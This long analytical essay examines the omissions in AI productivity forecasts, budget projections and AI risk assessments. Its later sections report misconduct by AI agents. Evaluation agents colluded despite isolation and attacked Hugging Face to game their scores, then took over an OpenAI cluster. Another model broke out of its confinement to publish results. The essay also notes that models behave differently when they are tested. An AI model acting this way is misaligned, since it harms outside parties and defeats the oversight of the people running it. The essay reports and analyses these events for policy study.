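The exposed share is 19.9%, from a study that rated which tasks AI could help with. Another study suggested that AI would be cheap enough to use on only about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy's tasks. Experiments with AI assistants pointed to a 27% saving in labour, and labour makes up 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks. The result is

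0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070

or 0.7% over ten years, which is 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's headline figure is 0.66%, because he used a slightly lower labour share.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used the same method and got a gain of about 20%. Its experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8%. The paper projected this forward to an average productivity effect of 175%, then multiplied that by the 19.9% and the 57%.

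That result is 28 times Acemoglu's. Replacing 27% with 175% accounts for a factor of 6.5. The remaining factor of 4.3 comes from dropping the 23%, which assumes that employers will use AI on every task where it could help. The 175% also doesn't belong in this formula, which uses savings, because a saving can't exceed 100%. It appears to be a gain in output per hour, and someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour saves 64% of the time.

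| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Labour saving of 64% instead of 27% | 1.7% |
| All exposed tasks worth automating, instead of 23% | 3.1% |
| Both changes | 7.3% |
| Both changes, with 175% in place of 64% | 19.9% |

Forecasts also depend on how they define exposure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adopted Acemoglu's framework but counted a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Under that definition, if the share of every job that AI could do rose from 45% to 55%, a country would go from having no exposed jobs to having all its jobs exposed.

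All these differences concern values inside the calculation, so they would produce modelled error, as the term is used in the bookkeeping formula for solar power. Better data on adoption and time savings would reduce this error.

### What the multiplication leaves out

Acemoglu's theory allows for AI to create new tasks, but his estimate covers only savings on existing ones. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on a forum for effective altruists, objects that he claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy and then excludes the most important channels, some in a single sentence. This is a fair criticism of the paper's broad framing, but Hulten's theorem can't easily handle a product that has no price or sales yet.

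The omissions push the estimate in both directions.

| Effect left out | Error it causes in the estimate |
|---|---|
| New tasks, products and kinds of business | Usually too low |
| Faster research, including research on AI | Too low, mostly in later years |
| Physical work by robots | Too low |
| Retraining, reorganisation and time between jobs | Too high, mostly in early years |
| Fraud, cyberattacks and accidents | Too high |

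Faster research could outweigh everything in the formula. Suppose, using invented numbers, that TFP would grow by 1% a year without AI, and that AI speeds up research enough to raise this to 1.1%. The extra growth adds about 1% over ten years, more than Acemoglu's whole estimate, because research affects the productivity of every task, whereas his savings apply to 4.6% of them. Whether AI will have an effect of that size is much less certain. A new idea raises output only after somebody has tested it, built something with it and persuaded customers to buy it, and AI may help people find ideas faster without much changing those later steps.

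Robots matter for a similar reason. The exposure ratings describe what software can do at a desk, so most cleaning, building and nursing falls in the 80% of tasks that the formula counts as unaffected. If robots become cheap, the exposed share will be too low, and measuring office work more carefully won't correct it.

Harms are harder to classify because some of them add to GDP. Acemoglu warns that AI may create new tasks with negative social value, such as designing software to manipulate people online. Sales of such software add to GDP, and so do sales of protection against it. Leaving out these harms may therefore have little effect on a GDP forecast but a large effect on an estimate of how much better off people will be.

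Because the costs tend to come before the benefits, the same omissions could make a five-year forecast too high and a thirty-year forecast too low.

### The official figures

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the budget projections that the US Congress uses. Its projections assume AI will raise productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points for 2026 to 2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections*. If that applies in each year, it adds about 1% to output over the decade. The reporters Lawder and Cowan called the boost "nominal", meaning tiny. CBO (2026) expects the economy to grow 1.8% a year in 2027 and 2028, as slower labour force growth and the fading effect of the 2025 tax and spending law offset the gain from generative AI.

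The Trump administration expects the economy to grow 3.0% a year. *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, infers that AI is a significant part of the reason. At 3.0%, the economy would be about 12% larger after ten years than at the CBO's 1.8%. The administration projects that the deficit will halve, partly because of this faster growth.

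The UK's independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the official forecasts for British budgets. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, forecasts that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term. The 2025 edition gave the same figure and explained that the boost over five years would probably be smaller than the boost from computers and communications before 2008. The share of British businesses that use AI doubled in the two years to September 2026, but only to 30%.

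The OBR thinks the boost could reach as much as 0.8 points within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of the decade, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). If the boost rose evenly to 0.2 points in the fifth year and then to 0.8 in the tenth, productivity would be 3.4% higher after ten years, but only 0.6% higher after five. The budget forecast stops after five years, so it would miss more than four-fifths of the possible gain.

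The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimates a higher boost for Britain, at 0.4 to 1.2 points a year over the next decade, according to the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market*. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is useful here mainly for the channels it lists. In a 2026 paper on the UK, it expects AI to raise productivity by automating tasks and improving processes, and also by speeding up innovation and making new products possible.

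| Source | Quantity and horizon | Effects included | Effects excluded | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | US productivity growth, +0.1 points, 2026 to 2036 | Wider use of generative AI | Changes to tax, spending and tariff policy after early December 2025 | The baseline holds policy fixed |
| OBR, central forecast | UK productivity growth, +0.2 points a year by the fifth year | Benefits that build as adoption grows | Gains after the fifth year, and shocks | Size and timing are highly uncertain |
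| OBR, longer view | UK productivity growth, up to +0.8 points a year within ten years | Larger benefits as use spreads | Not part of the budget forecast | Most of the effect comes after five years |
| OECD | UK labour productivity growth, +0.4 to 1.2 points a year over a decade | Gains where AI can do much of the work, mainly office-based services | Sectors with little exposure count for little | The UK has a large share of exposed services |
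| IMF | UK TFP, a potential gain | Automation, better processes, faster innovation, new products | Costs and harms are not among the listed channels | Gains depend on how well firms adopt AI |

The rows are not directly comparable. The CBO's figure covers a decade, while the OBR's 0.2 is the rate reached at the end of five years. Labour productivity also includes the extra output from buying more equipment, which TFP leaves out. Even so, the OECD's figures for the UK range from two to six times the OBR's central one, partly because the horizons differ. All these bodies treat AI's effect on productivity as a gain of uncertain size and include no case in which it is a loss.

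### Electricity for data centres

The productivity estimates mostly leave out AI's electricity use. *Energy and AI*, the IEA's April 2025 report, estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption. In its base case, they use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 1,200 in 2035. Its other cases range from about 700 to 1,700 in 2035.

The figures cover servers, storage, cooling and other equipment in all data centres, including those that store email or stream video, so they overstate the electricity AI uses. They leave out phones and laptops, the networks that connect them, and cryptocurrency mining. The IEA's *Electricity 2024* had counted cryptocurrency mining together with data centres and put the total at about 460 terawatt-hours for 2022. A reader comparing that with the 415 terawatt-hours for 2024 could wrongly conclude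 that consumption had fallen, because the later figure excludes cryptocurrency mining.

Growth in the base case follows a pattern that resembles the IEA's solar projections. Consumption grows by about 15% a year until 2030 and then by 5% a year, so the yearly increase drops from about 88 terawatt-hours to about 51. The slowdown may be justified, since companies have announced few projects for the 2030s and grid connections take years, but a lack of announced projects isn't evidence that growth will slow. Forecasts can also be too high. In 1999, Huber and Mills greatly overestimated the internet's electricity use.

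The data-centre projection also largely leaves out the electricity AI might save elsewhere, for example by running buildings more efficiently. The IEA analyses those savings separately. A grid planner needs only the projection, but a climate ministry also needs the estimated savings.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI itself can already be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The forecasts came from AI researchers, company leaders, the public, Todd himself and "superforecasters", who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events.

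| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluator METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
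| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | None so far |

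Most of these misses came from growth rates. The forecasters had been asked about each quantity by name, so none had been left out. Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. First, when progress sped up in 2024, he assumed a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, he read test scores on the wrong scale. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% equals one from 10% to 20%, but he treated it more like one from 10% to 12%. The flat solar projections had a similar flaw, adding the same amount each year to something that was multiplying.

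The error in the mathematics forecast is closer to a wrong value than to an omission, though it is the best candidate for a scope error. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions for which an American institute offers $1 million each. The result came 28 years before the researchers' median date, though Todd says formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a Millennium-style result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he thought the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas might be larger. He had included both abilities in the forecast but was mistaken about how they relate.

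The forecasts may also have left out a feedback loop. AI now does a growing share of AI research, which could speed up progress, and Todd says he gave too little weight to further acceleration. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over more and more of the work of improving AI, did include the loop. Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Similarly, solar forecasters who let growth feed back into cost did better. However, *AI 2027* is only one scenario, and AI company leaders also forecast well, so it is too early to attribute much of its accuracy to the loop. Todd also scored only questions that somebody had thought to ask, so his scores can't reveal developments that nobody considered.

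The errors went in both directions. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks too high. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, putting the largest company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Productivity after the breakthroughs

Forecasters who underestimated AI were right about GDP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its two-year range. Critics of the official estimates have to explain why such rapid progress in AI has had so little measurable effect on the economy.

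Part of the explanation is that AI revenue is small relative to the economy. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning is about a third of 1% of US output, and some of it comes from customers abroad. A mathematical proof adds nothing to GDP when it appears, and could add to it later only through products that use it. Most tasks in an economy also have nothing to do with mathematics.

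Todd's figure for AI use suggests that one of Acemoglu's inputs was too low. Acemoglu's formula assumes that AI will be worth using on 4.6% of tasks within ten years, but by Todd's figure people were already using it on 5.7% by the end of 2025. The two figures measure different things, because people may use AI for a task without saving anything. If AI did save 27% of the labour on those tasks, the formula gives a productivity gain of 0.9%, more than Acemoglu expected over the decade. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that is about 0.3 points a year, which normal fluctuations in productivity could easily hide.

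An effect of that size is hard to find in the British data. The OBR compared growth in output per worker from late 2024 to mid-2026 with growth before the pandemic. Growth rose from 1.1% to 3.7% a year in professional and technical services, where many people use AI. But it rose almost as much, from 1.1% to 3.2%, in hotels and restaurants, where few do, and fell from 2.5% to 0.3% in finance and insurance, which consists largely of office work.

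Revisions to past productivity statistics can be larger than the forecast effect of AI. In September 2026, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) changed its method for counting hours and revised average growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. This 0.6-point revision is three times the boost the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) expects from AI. Growth in output per worker, which matters most for incomes and taxes, hardly changed.

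We therefore can't use the productivity figures to distinguish the CBO's 0.1 points from 0.3 or even 0.5, but they are evidence against much larger effects so far. The 20% gain in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* is equivalent to 1.8 points a year. If it had arrived evenly, everything else in the American economy would have contributed only 0.3 points of the latest 2.1% productivity growth, though the gain may come later.

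### Whether unmeasured effects belong in a budget

Budget offices can defend leaving out effects that nobody has measured. Governments use baselines to judge tax and spending decisions, so a baseline should not depend on guesses that a minister could push upwards. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) explains that its central forecast assumes the government's stated policy and no shocks, good or bad, much as the CBO's baseline assumes current law. Overestimating revenue is also worse than underestimating it, because a government that spends a windfall before it arrives has to borrow if it never does, whereas one that receives an unexpected windfall can spend it later. The American administration's 3.0% assumption shows how much budgetary room optimism can create.

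The defence works well for benefits that will never appear in output or tax receipts. If people get free medical advice from a chatbot, they may be much better off, but the treasury collects nothing, so a budget forecast can rightly leave the benefit out. Better measurement may change which benefits appear in the figures. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* describes a separate account of AI's place in the economy that the ONS is compiling.

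It works less well for faster research or cheap robots, because these would raise output and taxes if they came. Nobody has measured these effects, but forecasts also include other things that can't be measured yet, such as next year's wages. The CBO and the OBR have accepted in principle that a forecast can include unmeasured effects, since both already count an AI boost that they can't detect in the data.

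The OBR includes some uncertain effects in its forecast and leaves out others. It judged that the Employment Rights Act, a 2025 law, would probably reduce the economy's potential output, but left this out because the size was "too uncertain to make an explicit adjustment". It also calls the scale and timing of AI's effect highly uncertain, but includes a gain of 0.2 points for it. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as more published research on AI.

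The choice matters to the government's finances. The OBR has estimated that productivity growth 0.5 points lower than forecast would add about £40 billion to yearly borrowing by 2030–31. By the same ratio, removing the 0.2 points for AI would add about £16 billion, while the government is on course to meet its main budget target for 2029–30 by £15 billion. The comparison is rough because the years and measures differ slightly, but if the OBR had waited for proof of AI's effect, it might well have reported that the government was about to miss its target.

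Tax revenue also depends on who receives the gain. The OBR notes that the UK taxes income from work more heavily than anything else. If AI moved £100 billion from wages taxed at 40% to profits taxed at 25% (the amount and both rates are invented), the treasury would lose £15 billion without any change in GDP, and an estimate of productivity alone would miss the loss.

The defence is weaker for longer forecasts. Over five years, the omitted effects of faster research are probably small, so the OBR's caution causes little error, but over thirty years they could be the largest item. American budget debates often cover periods that long, and AEI's summary of the CBO's projections includes Social Security and Medicare deficits for 2047 to 2056. A small yearly gain from research, compounded over thirty years, would change those deficits noticeably.

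Side cases would let a budget office keep its cautious baseline and still show the effects it leaves out. The OBR published two in 2025, but neither isolates AI. In the upside case, productivity growth reaches 1.5% because AI provides a larger boost and recent weakness proves temporary. In the downside case, growth stays at 0.5%, its average since the financial crisis according to the statistics available at the time, and the case includes no damage from AI. A treasury official could not use them to work out how much of the £50 billion improvement in the upside case depends on AI, or how a costly transition would affect the budget.

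## AI risk assessments and the risks they leave out

Risk assessments are meant to cover the harms that budget offices omit from their AI forecasts. Lawmakers, scientists, emergency planners and AI companies each write their own. These assessments rarely produce a single number, so nobody can calculate their omission error by subtraction. A cruder check is to look up, after AI causes harm, whether the assessment covered that kind of harm, from that kind of system, at that stage of the system's life.

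### A law built on intended purposes

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use the supplier states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The proposal would ban a few purposes, such as social scoring by public authorities. It listed others as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, judging creditworthiness and marking exams, and would require suppliers to test and document those systems. Suppliers of chatbots would mainly have to make clear that people were talking to a machine. Suppliers of most other systems would have no new duties.

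In the impact assessment for the proposed EU AI Act, European Commission staff compared the proposal with a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, and a law covering all AI. They expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. They estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4% of its value. This estimate only works for a system with a price and a known use.

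A general-purpose model has no single use. Suppose one company trains a language model and another uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the 2021 proposal, the second company would have had all the duties of a high-risk supplier, though it could not see how the model had been trained. The first would have had almost no duties because it had not named a purpose for the model. If a thousand companies built on the same model, a fault in it would reach all their customers, and the law would have required each of those companies to deal with the fault, but not the company able to fix it.

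The Commission could have known about such models. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which could translate, summarise and answer questions. As with the ITU and the mobile internet, the technology existed but did not fit properly into any of the categories.

In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the EU governments' negotiations, proposed making the gap explicit by stating that selling a general-purpose system did not by itself bring it under the AI Act. France, the next chair, reversed this, and in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments agreed to apply some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. The European Parliament added separate duties for these models in June 2023. That autumn France, Germany and Italy argued for voluntary codes instead, partly to protect their own AI companies, but they mostly lost.

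The final act, from 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Every supplier must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, and the Commission can designate others. Suppliers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

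The original scope proved inadequate within 19 months. This did less harm than it might have, because the act was still a draft and legislators could amend it, although the duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. A published forecast cannot be amended in the same way.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how suppliers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the duties. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed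 only the safety chapter.

The EU AI Act still leaves out military and national security uses, which remain the responsibility of EU governments. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This exclusion is meant to avoid burdening laboratories with rules written for products. In 2021 it would have seemed harmless, because a model used only inside a laboratory was unlikely to hurt anyone outside it.

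### Two editions of an international report

The *International AI Safety Report* has almost the opposite scope. Its first full edition, from January 2025, covers only general-purpose AI. This excludes a system built solely to score loan applications, the kind of system the Commission had in mind in 2021. The UK government commissioned the report after hosting an AI safety summit in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the roughly 100 experts who write it, and a panel nominated by thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations advises them.

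The second edition, from February 2026, is narrower still and covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. It argues that the evidence on these risks is the least certain, so careful review is most useful there, and that other bodies, such as a new United Nations scientific panel, could cover the rest.

| Between 2025 and 2026 | Risks with their own section |
|---|---|
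| Kept | Harmful fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs |
| Dropped | Bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage, market concentration, the gap between countries in AI research |
| Added | Loss of human autonomy, such as people relying on AI to think for them |

The dropped risks still existed, and the 2026 edition did not suggest otherwise. But a minister who reads only that edition may conclude that bias matters less than it did a year earlier, which is the kind of mistake the students with the shortened fault tree made.

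Events have done little to test the report's list of risks, but it has held up so far. The 2025 edition included loss of control but recorded broad agreement that AI at the time lacked the necessary abilities. The 2026 edition warned that models increasingly behaved differently when they could tell that someone was testing them. Within six months, AI agents in a laboratory had broken through the barriers around them. If that counts as a small loss of control, the 2025 edition was right to list the risk but may have underestimated it, and the 2026 edition had begun to correct the estimate.

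### The UK's risk register

The Cabinet Office decides what goes in the UK's *National Risk Register*, the public version of a secret government assessment. Officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each emergency, then rate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. They consider attacks over the next two years, and accidents and natural hazards over the next five. Local councils, emergency services and companies use the ratings to decide what to prepare for.

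The UK's 2023 National Risk Register gave AI no scenario and no rating. A short passage described it as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem that gradually weakens a country rather than a sudden emergency. Climate change and antibiotic resistance were also classed as chronic risks. The passage mentioned misinformation and economic competitiveness, and pointed to the summit the UK was about to host. The Cabinet Office later moved chronic risks out of the register into a separate document, published in 2025.

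This makes sense, because a fire chief can't rehearse for a slow change in the labour market. The register's other categories also offer some protection, much as the ITU's traffic categories did. If AI agents shut down part of the electricity grid, the emergency would resemble the cyberattack and blackout scenarios that the register already rates. But those ratings would have to account for AI, and the register has no entry where a reader can check whether they do. An attack that no person intended would also fit awkwardly in a scheme that separates malicious acts from accidents.

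The Covid-19 pandemic tested the assessment behind the register, though no AI emergency has. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its planning centred on influenza. It criticised officials for relying on one worst-case scenario, for which they planned mainly to cope with the disease rather than stop it spreading.

### What AI companies track

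AI companies set the scope of their own safety frameworks, the documents in which they promise to test models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when they find them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023 and rewritten in April 2025, is based on the belief that only a limited number of abilities could create new risks of severe harm. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

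Persuasion failed this test, and OpenAI removed it from its tracked categories. The company said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning, and misuse investigations. Within months, the EU's code had named harmful manipulation as one of its four risks, and Google DeepMind had added it to its own framework. Anthropic's policy that year had formal thresholds for weapons and for AI that automates AI research, but listed cyberattacks only as a subject for study.

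| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | AI that speeds up AI research | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Partly, under "model autonomy" | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Added |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Yes | Studied, no threshold | Yes | No |
| EU code, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly, under loss of control | Yes |

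OpenAI still has to assess manipulation for European regulators. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company applies the EU's rules and a Californian law on frontier AI, describes that work as early-stage. A company can therefore leave a risk out of one document and include it in another, and a reader who checks only one will draw the wrong conclusion.

The frameworks also differ in when they apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, lists evaluations during training, before release and after release as a common element. But the consequences of a test often depend on release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" ability in a tracked category, and requires them during development only at the top level, "Critical". When OpenAI announced the 2025 version, it promised to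 publish its findings with each release of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), so the promise does not cover models it never releases.

AI risk assessments only partly cover use inside the company. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers powerful agents that only its staff use, and Google DeepMind's covers some large internal deployments. The Californian law requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and OpenAI's governance document accordingly covers internal deployment "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades the companies, urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely instead of after. These documents don't settle whether a laboratory test of an unreleased model counts as use.

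### Counting the risks an assessment mentions

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of the risks that published frameworks name. Its first version, from 2024, sorted them into seven domains and 23 subdomains, such as privacy or weapons. The average framework mentioned 34% of the subdomains, or about eight, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. The most thorough document covered 16, or 70%, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*.

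Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the frameworks and loss of privacy in 61%, but only 12% mentioned the pollution of public information and 2% the welfare of AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped discrimination and privacy, among other subjects, in 2026, and these figures support its view that others were already covering them.

MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes Version 4 of the database, which adds nine frameworks and contains over 1,700 coded risks. The researchers have also added a 24th subdomain, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. The 34% figure is therefore the 2024 average and shouldn't be used as the current one. Adding a subdomain can change a framework's coverage even if its text stays the same. A framework that mentioned eight subdomains covered 35% of the old list, but covers only 33% of the new one unless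 it also discusses interacting systems.

A low score is not necessarily a fault. A guide to preventing AI-assisted bioterrorism should score about 4%, because it covers only one subject. The score also doesn't measure depth, so a framework that gives privacy one sentence gets the same credit for it as one that devotes a chapter to it. Every subdomain counts equally, regardless of how much harm it could cause.

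The count also shares a weakness with Japan's technology surveys, because the researchers built the list of subdomains from the frameworks themselves. The 34% therefore compares the frameworks only with one another, and a framework that covered every subdomain could still omit a risk that none of the others mention.

The researchers have also applied the list to more than 1,000 laws and other government documents, in a joint project described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). They used a language model to rate each document, so the individual ratings are less reliable than a careful reader's. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, security weaknesses and governance failures appear in the most documents. The five subdomains that appear in the fewest are multi-agent risks (the new 24th subdomain), AI welfare, the concentration of power, environmental harm, and economic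 and cultural devaluation.

### Why a short list can be better

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency has 100 days of expert time and needs 20 days to assess any one risk well enough to act on. It can assess five risks properly. If it spreads its time over twelve, each gets about eight days. Its score on the MIT count would more than double, but a minister couldn't rely on any of the twelve assessments.

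A short list of risks also helps avoid meaningless thresholds. OpenAI requires that a risk be measurable, and a threshold for "dangerous persuasion" is of little use if no test shows when a model has crossed it. But this requirement favors risks that are easy to test, which are not always the largest. Manipulation is hard to measure partly because it works slowly and on many people at once, which might also make it serious.

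The argument from enforcement is strongest for laws, because a company has to know in advance whether a rule applies to it and a court has to be able to check. A system's intended purpose is written in its manual, and an engineer can count the operations used to train it, so both can serve as boundaries. A general duty to prevent all harm from AI would sound broader but be nearly impossible to enforce. On this view, the Commission was right in 2021 to look for a clear boundary but unlucky in the one it chose. The final act kept that boundary and added a second one.

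These arguments justify assessing only a few risks in depth, but not omitting the others. It takes one line to name a risk and say that nobody has assessed it. The EU's code, for example, covers four risks closely and still requires companies to look for more. A short list is also adequate only if someone else covers the remaining risks, and hardly anyone covered the effects of many AI agents working together.

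### The breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran copies of the models as agents on separate tasks and intended them to have no contact with one another or with the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

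No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and went along with it to help the group. Of 533 agents that had been in contact for some hours before the attack began, over 90% soon took part. OpenAI's account quotes a few that refused.

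The attack lasted days. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents gained extensive access to Hugging Face's systems, obtained limited private data, and later took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI customers' data was not affected. The terms METR agreed to did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so most public information on that question comes from OpenAI.

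An assessment tied to release could not have prevented this, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The law would have been little help either, because the model had never been on the market and the damage was far below the Californian law's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in losses.

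A release review might have missed the danger even in a model about to be released to customers. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings in this kind of test, and found that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. If a model did this in 30% of runs without them (an invented figure) and 0.3% with them, a reviewer who ran the customer version 100 times would have about a 74% chance of seeing no attempts. That result would be accurate for the product but misleading about the risk inside the laboratory.

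OpenAI had a good reason for running the test without those protections. When it disclosed the incident, it explained that it wanted to estimate the most its models could do, and that safeguards would have hidden their full capabilities. METR's comparison of company policies lists this kind of full-strength testing among the commitments in a good policy. The frameworks covered evaluation mainly as a way to discover dangers, and included much less about dangers that could occur during evaluation.

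OpenAI had tracked cyberattacks as a risk since 2023 and was testing for them when the agents got into Hugging Face, but its monitoring did not cover the evaluations involved. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains that it had concentrated its monitoring on staff use and the main training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It found afterwards that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

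Scope doesn't explain everything, though. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had left this model unmonitored because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In the terms used for solar forecasts, a wrong value inside the assessment led to the exclusion. OpenAI also had a communication failure that a perfect scope would not have corrected. One of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what that meant.

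Cost played a part too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored, so a company that thinks a test is safe has a financial reason not to monitor it.

There was another sign that year that tests before release miss things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for days. When staff began using it, it behaved in ways that the company's evaluations had not captured. In one case, it was told to post results only on the company's internal chat system, but it spent an hour finding a way past the barriers confining it and published the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met such barriers. OpenAI withdrew the model from staff, wrote new tests based on these failures, and restored access with closer monitoring.

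That episode supports assessing internal use, because a small, monitored deployment exposed the fault before customers had the model. OpenAI published its account on 20 July and reported no serious evasion of safeguards since staff regained access, a claim that covered only staff use of that one model. On the same day, the company's investigators connected the agents in the cyberattack tests to the breach at Hugging Face.

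Anthropic had the same gap. After OpenAI's disclosure, it said it had evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### What OpenAI's rules now cover

OpenAI responded by moving its checks earlier. In August it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The research model behind the breach was roughly comparable to Sol, so the new rule would have covered it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training of a frontier model, which would put an assessment long before release.

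OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is the fullest statement. It divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. The table follows the summary in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers, with no live internet in training | Isolation and monitoring |
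| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages, source code | Training and testing for good behaviour, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | The same training and filters, plus investigation of misuse afterwards |

During research, OpenAI now monitors everything its frontier models do. It continually tests the barriers by having teams of its own models try to escape. If a model reaches the internet, the system pauses the work and alerts security staff. Before employees get a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Outside parties test the most capable models before release. OpenAI has also held back models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

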